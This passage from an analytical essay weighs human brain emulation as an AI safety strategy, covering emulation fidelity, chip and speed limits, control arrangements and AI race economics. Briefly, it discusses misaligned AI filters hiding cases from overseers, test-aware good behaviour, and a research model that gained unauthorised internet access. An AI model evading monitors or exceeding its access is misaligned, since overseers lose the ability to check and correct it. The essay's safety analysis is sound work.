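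Predictive brain models are the furthest from emulation. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) plans ten rounds of experiments, each covering another area of mental function. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. One scanner locates their brain activity to within about a millimetre, and another tracks it millisecond by millisecond. The researchers will train a single model on data from many people and test it on conditions left out of the training data. They hope that matching both kinds of recording and behaviour will make the model more detailed than either recording alone.

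The project's aims are scientific and medical, and its description includes no claim about motives. If an AI developer later built a system on such a model, the evidence that the system had human motives would be its accurate predictions of activity in small patches of brain, each containing a great many neurons, during laboratory tasks. A system could predict that activity well and still have motives quite different from people's.

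### Would a full-detail copy be the same person?

Even a copy that keeps all the biology might not think like the original for long. The sceptical essay distinguishes the rules for how neurons respond from moment to moment from the rules for how synapses change. The response rules seem robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules for synaptic change seem delicate, because antidepressants alter emotional responses, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and lost sleep disrupts the process that makes memories last. According to the essay, an emulation that got these rules slightly wrong would be coherent and recognisable, but would gradually change like someone exposed to a drug for a long time. It might learn differently, respond to events with the wrong emotions and develop a different personality.

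The drug comparison is partly reassuring, because most people who take antidepressants for years keep their loyalties and their sense of right and wrong. But a drug acts on a living brain that can adapt to it, and doctors know roughly what to expect. An error in a plasticity rule could change synapses in a way that no drug does, and the emulation might lack whatever process would correct it. If an error strengthened one class of synapse by an extra 0.1% a day (an invented figure), those synapses would be 0.7% too strong after a week, which a test would probably miss. They would be 44% too strong after a year if nothing corrected the error.

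Researchers also have no good way to measure the rules. They would need to follow particular synapses in a living brain for days or weeks, but the methods that can image every synapse destroy the tissue, so they give only one snapshot. Neurons grown in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but their conditions may not resemble those in a brain.

Operators could limit the damage by reloading the emulation from its original scan every few days. This would suit a trusted adviser who answers separate questions, but a safety researcher would forget recent results after each reload. Repeatedly erasing a person's memories is also one of the wrongs that Bradley and Saad describe.

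### Are people safer than machines?

The essay expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would be safer than an AI system, because people aren't reliably trustworthy and no human has ever faced an emulation's circumstances. A decent person might behave quite differently after learning that they are one of 50 copies, that their employer can restart them at will, and that they supervise systems more powerful than any government. Developers can also see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a living brain, and they will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing the model.

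Salamon's answer to the first point is that a project needs only a few people and can select them on the evidence of decades of conduct, helped by people's long experience of one another. Defenders can answer the point about inspection by noting that an emulation is software too. Its operators could read the state of every synapse, pause it at any moment, or run it twice with one signal altered. AI models' advantage is the existing research on interpreting them, though much of what happens inside them is still hard to explain.

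Selecting a trustworthy person to copy is a strong answer to doubts about an emulation's motives if the copy is faithful, but a weak one for every cheaper substitute. A trusted judge's 30 years on the bench are evidence about the judge's brain, but they are evidence about a distilled student only to the extent that the student behaves like the judge in situations where nobody has compared them. A scanless emulation has no such record.

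Testing is less convincing than selection. An intelligent emulation that knows what it is will suspect that any apparent chance to escape is staged, and erasing its memory of earlier tests would not remove the suspicion. Its good behaviour might therefore reflect caution rather than good motives. AI models pose the same problem, so testing gives emulations no clear advantage over them.

Copying can also change a population's values even when no individual changes. At the 2024 workshop, Rao reports, Maria Avramidou argued that successful emulations should start with human values, so nobody would have to specify them in advance. Natural selection would then act on the copies. For example, if customers mostly bought copies of whoever complained least, uncomplaining emulations would soon be the majority, even if none of them had changed. Avramidou thought people could shape the environment so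 that selection favoured cooperation with humans. Whoever controls the copying would have to accept lower profits to do that.

### What a test of motives would have to measure

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest several scales for judging an emulation's behaviour. One runs from scattered personality traits to a complete profile, another from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones, and a third from learning over seconds to learning over years. An emulation would have to score high on all of them to preserve motives. But their survey doesn't cover whether an emulation would preserve personality, and they say the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations of any kind.

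Testing could begin before the scan. The volunteer would answer questions and make real choices, including some in which doing the right thing meant giving up money or making an effort. Researchers would keep part of the record secret from the team building the emulation. They would also repeat some of the questions a month later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the volunteer gives the same answer 85% of the time and the emulation matches the volunteer 84% of the time. If a language model trained on the volunteer's letters scores 83%, the test has barely distinguished a copied mind from an imitation, and researchers would need harder questions on which the imitation fails.

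They would also need to check that the copy acts for the same reasons as the original. One way is to interfere with both and compare the effects. If a sedative made the volunteer more trusting, a simulated dose should do the same to the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues also want evaluations to test responses to controlled interference, as well as predictions of ordinary activity.

Behavior over months is the hardest part to test, because scanning kills the original. Nobody can find out how the volunteer, or an animal whose brain was sliced up, would have changed over the following year. The best available option is to compare groups, by putting several emulations through a year of experience and checking whether they change about as much as living people do, and in similar ways. That would catch severe drift, but it could not show that a particular person's motives had developed as they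 would have if that person had lived.

### What worm and fly models have passed

No worm model has come close to such a test. Real worms learn to seek smells they associate with food and to avoid those they associate with harm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, OpenWorm, which began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but following chemical trails and learning remain future goals. The more recent BAAIWorm adds simple sensing and a realistic zigzag path.

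Fly models have advanced faster, and some have attracted exaggerated claims. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, with a video of a simulated fly walking to food, grooming and eating. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is the earlier model by Shiu and colleagues, which has no learning. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The parts of a fly most like motives are hunger, arousal, mating state and learning. Eon acknowledges that these all change how a real fly responds and that the model largely lacks them.

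Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton posted a preprint in response, *The digital sphinx* (2026), according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Brunton's team connected a worm's neural wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, and the fly walked. Trained connections can evidently make the wrong brain produce convincing behaviour, so good behaviour is weak evidence that a brain model is right. One reviewer asked how the researchers could have discovered from the results that the brain was the wrong one if they had not already known. The same question applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses a fly's real wiring as the structure of a trained controller.

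The most informative experiment so far involved no training. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the mapped brain and nerve cord of one fly into a network of 172,433 spiking neurons and kept every setting from Shiu and colleagues' model. In a simulated body, the network reached 95% of the odour sources in nine walled arenas. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, the network reached 18%.

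A hand-written rule did the steering, using the difference in smell between left and right. The network supplied the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. This balance is about as simple as a motive can be. The mapped wiring produced it and the shuffled wiring mostly did not, which is evidence that wiring can encode a motive.

The learning experiment was less reassuring. Minnick and colleagues added a rule, based on how real flies learn, that weakens certain synapses when a punishment signal arrives. A fly should learn to avoid an odour if it is punished while smelling it, but not if it is punished with no odour present. They tested 20 simulated flies in each condition.

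| Network | Flies reaching the odour after punishment with it | Flies reaching the odour after punishment without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring as mapped | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| One class of synapse reduced to 15% of its strength | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The network that used the wiring as mapped learned to avoid an odour that had never accompanied the punishment. About two-thirds of its memory-forming neurons were active with or without an odour present, whereas in a real fly 5–10% respond to an odour. The punishment signal therefore weakened their synapses in either case. The same network had found 95% of the odour sources, so a test of navigation alone would have missed the fault. In a human emulation, a similar fault might leave conversation and judgement intact for weeks while the emulation learned the wrong lessons from experience.

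Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways outside the body whose function biologists already knew, and seven behaved as they do in real flies. Some of the others depend on electrical connections or background activity that the wiring map doesn't record. The experiment did not test whether the model resembled the particular fly it came from more closely than it resembled other flies.

That comparison requires data on the activity and wiring of the same animal's brain. In September 2026 Google Research released a preliminary version of such a dataset, called Fish Fire&Wire, for a larval zebrafish.

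## How many emulations would a safety strategy need, and how fast could they run?

Supporters of emulation can accept every estimate of its hourly cost and still argue that almost any price would be worth paying if a few copied researchers worked out how to build safe AI before anyone built the dangerous kind. Their argument is strongest if the copies think much faster than living people.

### How speed multiplies a lead

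Salamon made this argument with an example from the Second World War, when the United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. Suppose a project with a similar lead reaches emulation first and runs its copies at a thousand times real time. Before its rivals catch up, each copy has

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

in which to design safety measures. At a hundred times real time, each has 400 years. Salamon attached a condition, which was that there had to be a lot of hardware.

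A thousand copies running in real time would also do 4,000 person-years of work over the four years, but none of them would have more than four years to think. That matters in research where each result depends on the one before, since ten mathematicians working for a year can't necessarily do what one could do in ten years.

Speed helps less when the researchers have to wait for something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinking takes up 80% of a project's time and computer experiments take the other 20%. If the researchers think five times faster, the project takes 36% as long as before, so it goes 2.8 times faster. Even if they think a thousand times faster, the experiments take just as long, so the project can't go more than five times faster. At that speed, a week-long training run would feel like 19 years to an emulation waiting for it. Salamon saw an advantage in this, because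 slow computers would make it easier for the copies to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. That may well be safer, but 4,000 years of thought would then bring 4,000 years of progress only in work that is almost entirely theoretical.

### Where the limit of five times real time comes from

The sceptical 2026 essay behind the estimate of 20,000 H100s also calculates how fast those chips could run an emulation. The program solves each neuron's equations once for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. The essay assumes that all the chips must finish a step and exchange their spikes before any of them starts the next. Each step can therefore take at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) in real time, 20 at five times real time, and 10 at ten times.

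The arithmetic uses up much of that time:

86 billion neurons ÷ 20,000 chips = 4.3 million neurons per chip

4.3 million × 345 operations ÷ (1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 11 microseconds

At five times real time, the arithmetic leaves 9 microseconds of each step for updating synapses and sending messages. At ten times, the arithmetic alone takes longer than the whole step. The essay therefore puts the limit at roughly five times real time, but that is probably too high, because the chips' memory bandwidth seems to allow about three at best.

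| Speed relative to real time | Source of the figure | What a four-year lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Salamon's example | 4,000 years |
| 5 | The essay's limit | 20 years |
| 3 | Memory bandwidth of 20,000 H100s | 12 years |
| 1/65 | 2024 whole-brain simulation, neurons firing slowly | 22 days |
| 1/120 | The same simulation, neurons firing fast | 12 days |

A project that gained twelve to twenty years of thinking time in four years might still achieve a good deal, since that is a large part of a career. But Salamon also allowed that the leader might be only months ahead. A six-month lead would give two and a half years of thinking time at the essay's speed limit, compared with 500 years at a thousandfold speedup.

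### What would raise the limit

The essay holds the number of chips at 20,000 because adding more would make each emulation more expensive. A project that believed its work was decisive would add more anyway to gain speed, since each chip would simulate fewer neurons and synapses. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, running an emulation at a thousand times real time would take four million chips, or nearly seven million if 20,000 reach only three times real time. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

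Four million chips would cost about $100 billion a year at November rental prices. That is around twice the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A frightened government might pay that much for a thousand years of expert thought every year, so the supporters are right that a high price per hour doesn't rule out the strategy.

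Message delay is a harder problem, because spending more money does little to shorten it. At a thousand times real time, a step lasts 0.1 microseconds, while a message to another chip and back takes about one microsecond. Light travels only 20 metres through optical fibre during one step, and four million chips would fill many buildings. If every chip has to receive data from the others at every step, the network limits an emulation to less than a hundred times real time, however many chips it has.

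That requirement is stricter than it needs to be, because spikes take time to reach their targets. If no spike crosses from one chip to another in less than a millisecond of brain time, the chips can work through ten steps before they exchange anything. At a hundred times real time, they would have 10 microseconds for each exchange, which seems possible. But spreading a brain over more chips puts more neighbouring neurons on different chips, and spikes between neighbours have the shortest delays. Running at that speed would also need 400,000 to 700,000 chips working in step, and nobody has published measurements of spike delivery at close to that speed and scale. Five times real time is best read as the limit for one emulation on a fixed budget. With unlimited money, the limit is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

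Longer time steps would also reduce the arithmetic. The 2024 simulation used one-millisecond steps, but it lost accuracy even with much simpler neurons. A real spike lasts about a millisecond, so a model that follows the spike's shape needs shorter steps.

Accelerated hardware could in principle restore Salamon's figure, but neither BrainScaleS-2 nor Intel's Hala Point can hold anything close to a human brain. BrainScaleS-2 chips already run a thousand times faster than real time. Hala Point runs at up to 20 times real time, which would turn four calendar years into 80 years of emulated time.

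Running an emulation faster also makes it change sooner. After four years at five times real time, it has lived through 20 years, and the effects of any error in its learning rules have built up throughout. Reloading the original scan would undo those effects, but it would also erase what the emulation had learned, and the reason for running it fast was to let one mind build on its own results for a long time.

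### How many copies would fit on the world's chips?

If each copy does the work of only three to five people, a strategy that requires a lot of work would need many copies. The essay calculated that all the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026 could hold about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could hold about 20. The calculation used a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected growth from 10 million in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

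The total has grown faster than that. The Epoch AI newsletter estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grows at that rate for another year, 52 million will have been sold and 42 million will be running by the end of 2026. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply a higher total, with about 44 million already deployed in July.

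| End of year | H100-equivalents sold | Emulations on all of them, at 20,000 chips each | On 1%, at 20,000 chips each | On 1%, at 50,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 2026 | 52 million | 2,600 | 26 | 10 |
| 2027, if growth continues | 135 million | 6,800 | 68 | 27 |

The last row is a reasonable extrapolation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

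The H100-equivalent is also an awkward unit for estimating how many emulations chips could run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform, but an emulation needs memory far more than 8-bit arithmetic. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent even though it has much more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has been growing four- to four-and-a-half-fold a year, faster than arithmetic capacity, so the table may understate how many emulations the newer chips could run.

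However, all the chips for one emulation have to be close together, and many of the world's chips are at sites too small to run one. Liang describes more than 60 very large data centres, built or under construction, with about 12 million H100-equivalents in total. They could run 600 emulations at 20,000 chips each, or 240 at 50,000. This limit is easing because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

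A single developer has much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Ten emulations would have used between 8% and half of these, depending on how many the company actually had and how many each emulation needs. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. By the end of 2026, this would be enough for roughly 1,900 emulations in the United States and 260 in China, if neither country used its chips for anything else.

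These totals are ample for some plans. Studying an emulation as a specimen of human values takes only one copy. Testing a thousand enhanced variants for a hundred hours each would take ten emulation-sized clusters about four and a half months at three times real time. At that speed, ten copied researchers would do as much thinking as 30 living ones. But emulations could not supply a large workforce. If every AI chip sold by the end of 2026 ran emulations at that speed, they would equal about 7,800 people, fewer than many companies employ.

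### The uploading moonshot

The best-known recent plan built around a few fast copies comes from a researcher known as davidad, who proposed a way to upload human brains before 2040 if funding were unlimited. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue from 2023, davidad discusses the plan with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The dialogue's organiser describes copying safety researchers and running them faster as a third way to help safety research keep up with AI, alongside slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive. The hope was that a copied human would offer a better guarantee of good motives than the automated AI safety researcher OpenAI was then planning to build.

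Most of the discussion is about scanning. The plan would soak brain tissue in a gel that swells to 11 times its size in every direction, so that ordinary light microscopes can see its fine structure. The brain would then fill 1.9 cubic metres. A microscope that covers 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second would take about six million years to scan it, so finishing within ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. X-ray beams from particle accelerators might scan the brain with about $3 billion of equipment, but they can't distinguish the many kinds of protein in a neuron's membrane. X-rays would be enough only if researchers could infer those proteins from the shapes of the cells and the sizes of the synapses, and nobody knows whether that is possible. One participant estimated a 70% chance that the membrane proteins would hold up the project.

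These figures help the supporters' case in one respect. For the price of the microscopes, a project could run ten emulations continuously for more than 20 years at November rents. A plan that needs only a handful of copies spends most of its money on getting the first one, and the cost of each hour after that is a secondary matter. (The microscopes could go on to scan other people, who would then cost much less.)

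However, the proposal needs the copies to run fast, and on 20,000 H100s the speedup would be three- to fivefold. It also needs them to form new memories, which they might be unable to do if the model left out plasticity. The participants listed, but did not get to, the question of whether an upload would resemble the patient H.M., who lost that ability after brain surgery. A multiplied lead would not help a researcher in that condition, who could think for twenty years without building on anything from more than a few minutes earlier.

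### Emulated people in charge of AI workers

A mixed arrangement would leave most of the work to AI systems and have emulated people set the goals, settle hard cases and check samples of the results. But there may be far more work than a few emulated people can check, even at five times human speed.

The 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could instead hold about a million conversations with a cheap AI model. Suppose each conversation is a job that takes an hour, and emulated supervisors spend one minute on each of 1% of the jobs. They would need to supply 10,000 minutes of attention, or about 167 person-hours, every hour. That would take 56 emulations running at three times real time without sleep. They would need 1.1 million chips, 56 times as many as the AI they supervised.

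A workable arrangement would need other AI systems to sort through the work and pass only the important or suspicious cases to the emulated people, who would then see only what those systems selected. If the systems were misaligned or error-prone, even a trustworthy emulated overseer might never find out. Operators can reduce this risk by picking some cases for review at random and by planting known faults to check whether the systems flag them. These precautions would work just as well with a living overseer.

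### What would a copy add to a living expert?

At $200 an hour, living experts with the same AI tools could supply the 167 person-hours in the last example for about $33,000, while 56 emulations would cost $3.3 million. Human teams can also cover the whole day by working in shifts, so an emulation's ability to work at night is only a small advantage.

With copying, unlike hiring, a project that trusted one person above all others could put that person's judgement in ten places at once while vetting only one candidate. It could also run the copies on a sealed network, where they would have less opportunity to leak secrets or take bribes. But copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes, because they share the same training and blind spots. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. Three reviewers who err independently would all miss it less than 1% of the time,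 while three copies of one person might all miss it nearly 20% of the time. For checking work, a project would therefore do better to copy several different people, or to employ them.

Speed is the other advantage, and it may become more valuable as AI improves. If AI systems finish coding, searching and routine experiments in minutes, human judgement will take up most of a project's time. An emulation that thinks five times faster than a living person would then speed up the whole project nearly fivefold. Adding more living people could not achieve this if each decision depended on the last.

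But the people in charge of an AI system can usually get the same benefit by slowing it down. If it runs at a fifth of its normal speed, or pauses at each important decision, living supervisors have as much time to think about each step as fast emulations would have, and they need no extra chips. Emulations are better only when waiting is dangerous, for example because a rival will not wait.

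## Could a developer carry the penalty while rivals do not?

A developer that relies on emulations while its competitors use ordinary AI has to pay for the extra computing and still stay near the front of the field. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that emulated workers would earn enough to cover their costs, but his argument depends on an assumption that no longer looks safe.

### Emulated workers in a world without AI

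In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that researchers learn to model small pieces of a brain before anyone can program human-level intelligence. The economy would still need human labour most, so copying a skilled worker would be very profitable. In Hanson's example, an investor lends the price of the hardware for a new copy of an emulated contract lawyer, and the copy repays the loan from its fees. This works as long as a lawyer's wage covers the copy's running costs and leaves enough to make its life worth living. Each new copy lowers the wage a little. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to be copied at low wages, a few willing ones would be enough to fill the profession.

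In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware and utilities, once developers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Emulations therefore spread when their hardware costs less than a human wage, and they keep spreading until wages fall to near that cost.

Emulation hardware is still far too expensive. The 1994 essay supposed that a brain might need 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory. Later estimates for an emulation that can learn are about 1,200 times higher for arithmetic and 28 times higher for memory. At November 2026 rental prices, an hour of emulation would have to become about 300 times cheaper to match a professional who charges $200 an hour. That would take 14 years at the rate AI chips' performance per dollar has improved since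 2023, or 43 years at the rate memory per dollar improved between 2016 and 2025.

A patient investor could wait that long, but AI would be getting cheaper on the same chips. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. In a talk on the book, Hanson said he based this on asking AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5–10% of the way to human level, which implies another two to four centuries. That was a reasonable inference from their answers, but AI has progressed much faster since then.

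In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson described his book as an analysis of a world where emulations are the first cheap human-level AI. He had already written in his 1994 essay that the upload era would end once human-level AI reached a competitive hardware cost. AI agents now finish some long tasks for a few dollars, so for that kind of work, the era would be over before the first emulation ran.

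### Why comparative advantage does not rescue them

Economists' standard reply to the fear that better machines will leave people with nothing to do is comparative advantage, the principle that each producer does the work in which it gives up least. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, gives an example in which a unit of computing produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing for medicine would give up $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

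It might seem that emulated people could find a niche in the same way. But Smith's argument depends on computing being scarce for AI and irrelevant to people, since nobody can turn a doctor's spare hour into an AI engineer. An emulated doctor runs on chips that somebody could use for AI instead. Suppose the emulation produces the same $200 of value and needs 100 units of computing. Those units could earn $200,000 as engineers, so the appointment costs a thousand times what it is worth. The condition for running an emulation on shared chips is

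value of the emulation's hour > number of chips × value of an hour of AI work on each chip.

The 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could instead run one to three million conversations at once with a cheap AI model. If an hour of each conversation is worth ten cents to somebody, an hour of the emulation has to be worth at least $100,000 to justify using the chips. Building more chips might not lower that threshold. Smith argues that abundant AI makes society richer and so raises the value of AI's best uses, which keeps the cost of diverting chips from them high. That is encouraging for living workers, but it would also keep emulations expensive to run.

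Hanson's own growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, contains the same condition. Investors buy ordinary computers until a machine mind earns as much as an ordinary computer of the same price. The model doesn't distinguish emulations from other machine minds, but an emulation would have to earn much more to meet that condition once the ordinary computer can run a capable AI.

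Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes it possible to say how large the shortfall would be. He models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing, and in which computing keeps growing. In the long run, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Suppose AI needs α units of computing to do a job, and each unit costs A. An emulation with a compute penalty of P needs P times as many units, so

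earnings ÷ running cost ≤ (A × α) ÷ (A × P × α) = 1 ÷ P.

With a penalty of 100, an emulated worker earns back at most 1% of its running cost. Cheaper chips don't change this limit, because they lower the worker's wage and its running cost in the same proportion. A living person can get by on a wage set this way, because a person doesn't need to rent chips to live. This result applies to a distant future in which AI can replace every worker, and it doesn't cover jobs that AI can't yet do.

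Comparative advantage could apply again if emulations had their own hardware, such as a machine built around cheap ordinary memory, because its owner would give up little by running an emulation on it. But someone would have to build that machine, using factories, memory chips and electricity that AI companies also want. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee an adequate income. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point about human workers with the example of horses, which still have some uses but are far fewer than before the car. An emulation that couldn't earn enough to cover its electricity and repairs would need a subsidy even on a machine nobody else wanted.

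### Racing with a handicap

A developer that cares about safety may be willing to lose money but not the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which caution slows a team down. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

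A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to all the teams. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. With enmity at its maximum, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

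| What the teams know | Two teams, m = 1 | Two teams, m = 2 | Five teams, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 42% | 67% |

A larger m lowers the danger by making skill matter more relative to corner-cutting, while adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity e (up to a maximum of 1). If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking more risk and still expect to gain. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

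The teams in this model can give up safety a little at a time. An emulation project can shorten its tests, but it can't run three-quarters of a faithful emulation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also assumes that safety reduces capability, but it gives a government only two options, pausing completely or racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simpler illustration, which is not from any of these papers, shows what a fixed handicap does. Two teams have skills drawn at random between 0 and m. One of them uses emulations and loses d points for it, whatever its rival does. It wins only if its skill exceeds the rival's by more than d, so

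probability of winning = (m − d)² ÷ (2m²), for d below m.

A team with no handicap has a 50% chance of beating a single rival. That chance falls to 40.5% when d is a tenth of m and to 12.5% when d is half of m. Once d reaches m, the handicapped team never wins, because even the most skilled team can't overtake the least skilled rival. Extra rivals reduce the chance further. Against four rivals with no handicap, a team with d at half of m wins 0.6% of the time, compared with 20% without the handicap.

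Whether to accept the handicap depends on what the team would do otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the outcome is certain to be safe if the team wins with emulations, and that the rival's AI has a 50% chance of being safe. If the team could instead build a machine-learning system with a 90% chance of being safe and no handicap, the chance of a good outcome would be 70%. Using emulations beats that only if the team still wins at least 40% of the time, which requires a handicap of at most about a tenth of m. But if the team's machine-learning system would be as dangerous as the rival's, emulations improve the odds at any handicap below m. The case for racing with emulations is therefore strongest for people who think nobody can make machine learning safe, and weak for a team that has a reasonably safe alternative.

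A fixed number of points also understates a compute penalty, which recurs with every piece of work. *To regulate or not* (2019) comes closer, with a model in which developers must complete a series of steps, and those that follow safety procedures incur an extra cost and move more slowly. A long race would be even worse for an emulation project than a short one, because the gap keeps growing. If the unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, it is five steps ahead when the safe one has completed ten, and fifty ahead when the safe one has completed a hundred.

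A developer slowed by emulations may also abandon them under pressure from rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment had much lower stakes than a real AI race, and its participants were not running companies. Still, a developer that uses emulations would be behind most of the time and could catch up at any moment by switching them off.

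### How much lead would cover it?

A developer that is far enough ahead can afford to be inefficient. Suppose its best AI does a job for $1, and the AI needed for that job becomes ten times cheaper each year. Rivals that are two years behind have to pay $100 for the same job. If the leader's emulation costs 100 times as much as its own AI, the two sides are level. In general, if the cost of a given AI performance falls by a factor of f each year, a compute penalty of P uses up a lead of

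log P ÷ log f years.

The right value of f is uncertain. Better algorithms alone have cut costs about threefold a year. That rate is probably the best guide where rivals can buy the same chips as the leader. Overall prices have fallen five- to tenfold a year, and the price of matching the best models on graduate-level science questions has fallen 31-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in the cost of AI | Lead for a penalty of 100 | Lead for a penalty of 100,000 | Lead for a penalty of 1,000,000 |
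|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 10.5 years | 12.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 5.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 31-fold | 1.3 years | 3.4 years | 4.0 years |

The faster costs fall, the shorter the lead a developer needs to cover a given penalty, but a lead of a few months still covers very little. Six months would cover a 1.7-fold penalty if costs fell threefold a year and a 3.2-fold penalty if they fell tenfold. Even the four-year lead in Salamon's wartime example would cover only an 81-fold penalty at the slower rate.

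Unless emulations get cheaper too, a lead also covers the penalty only for a limited time, because the penalty grows as AI improves. The lead needed to cover it grows by a year every year. If AI progress is threefold a year, a developer with a five-year lead and a 100-fold penalty could do the same work for less than its rivals for about ten months. After that, the rivals could do it for less, even if the developer's own AI were still five years ahead of theirs.

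Developing emulation would probably use up some of a developer's lead before the first copy ran. The sceptical 2026 essay that supplied the chip estimates argues that even superintelligent AI would need about six months to produce a human emulation if everything went right, and more likely over a year. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, researchers would want to validate the method on at least one mouse, and preparing and scanning a human brain takes months more. A developer that reached AGI first would have to stay ahead throughout this work, and the computing penalty would begin only afterwards.

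Even a developer with a lead might not use it for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady pace. In one pattern of behaviour, the firm in front races until its AI is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Under some conditions, however, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race for ever. This can happen even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development at full speed.

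According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that in a race of this kind, developers have more trouble sustaining a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden from each other. Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about information, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. In a long race, a firm that can see its rival slow down has a better reason to slow down too.

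### The delays developers accepted in 2026

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argued that American and Chinese developers were rationally keeping the alignment tax as low as they could, and cited the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence. Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 fit that argument less well. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI then reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

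OpenAI also dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

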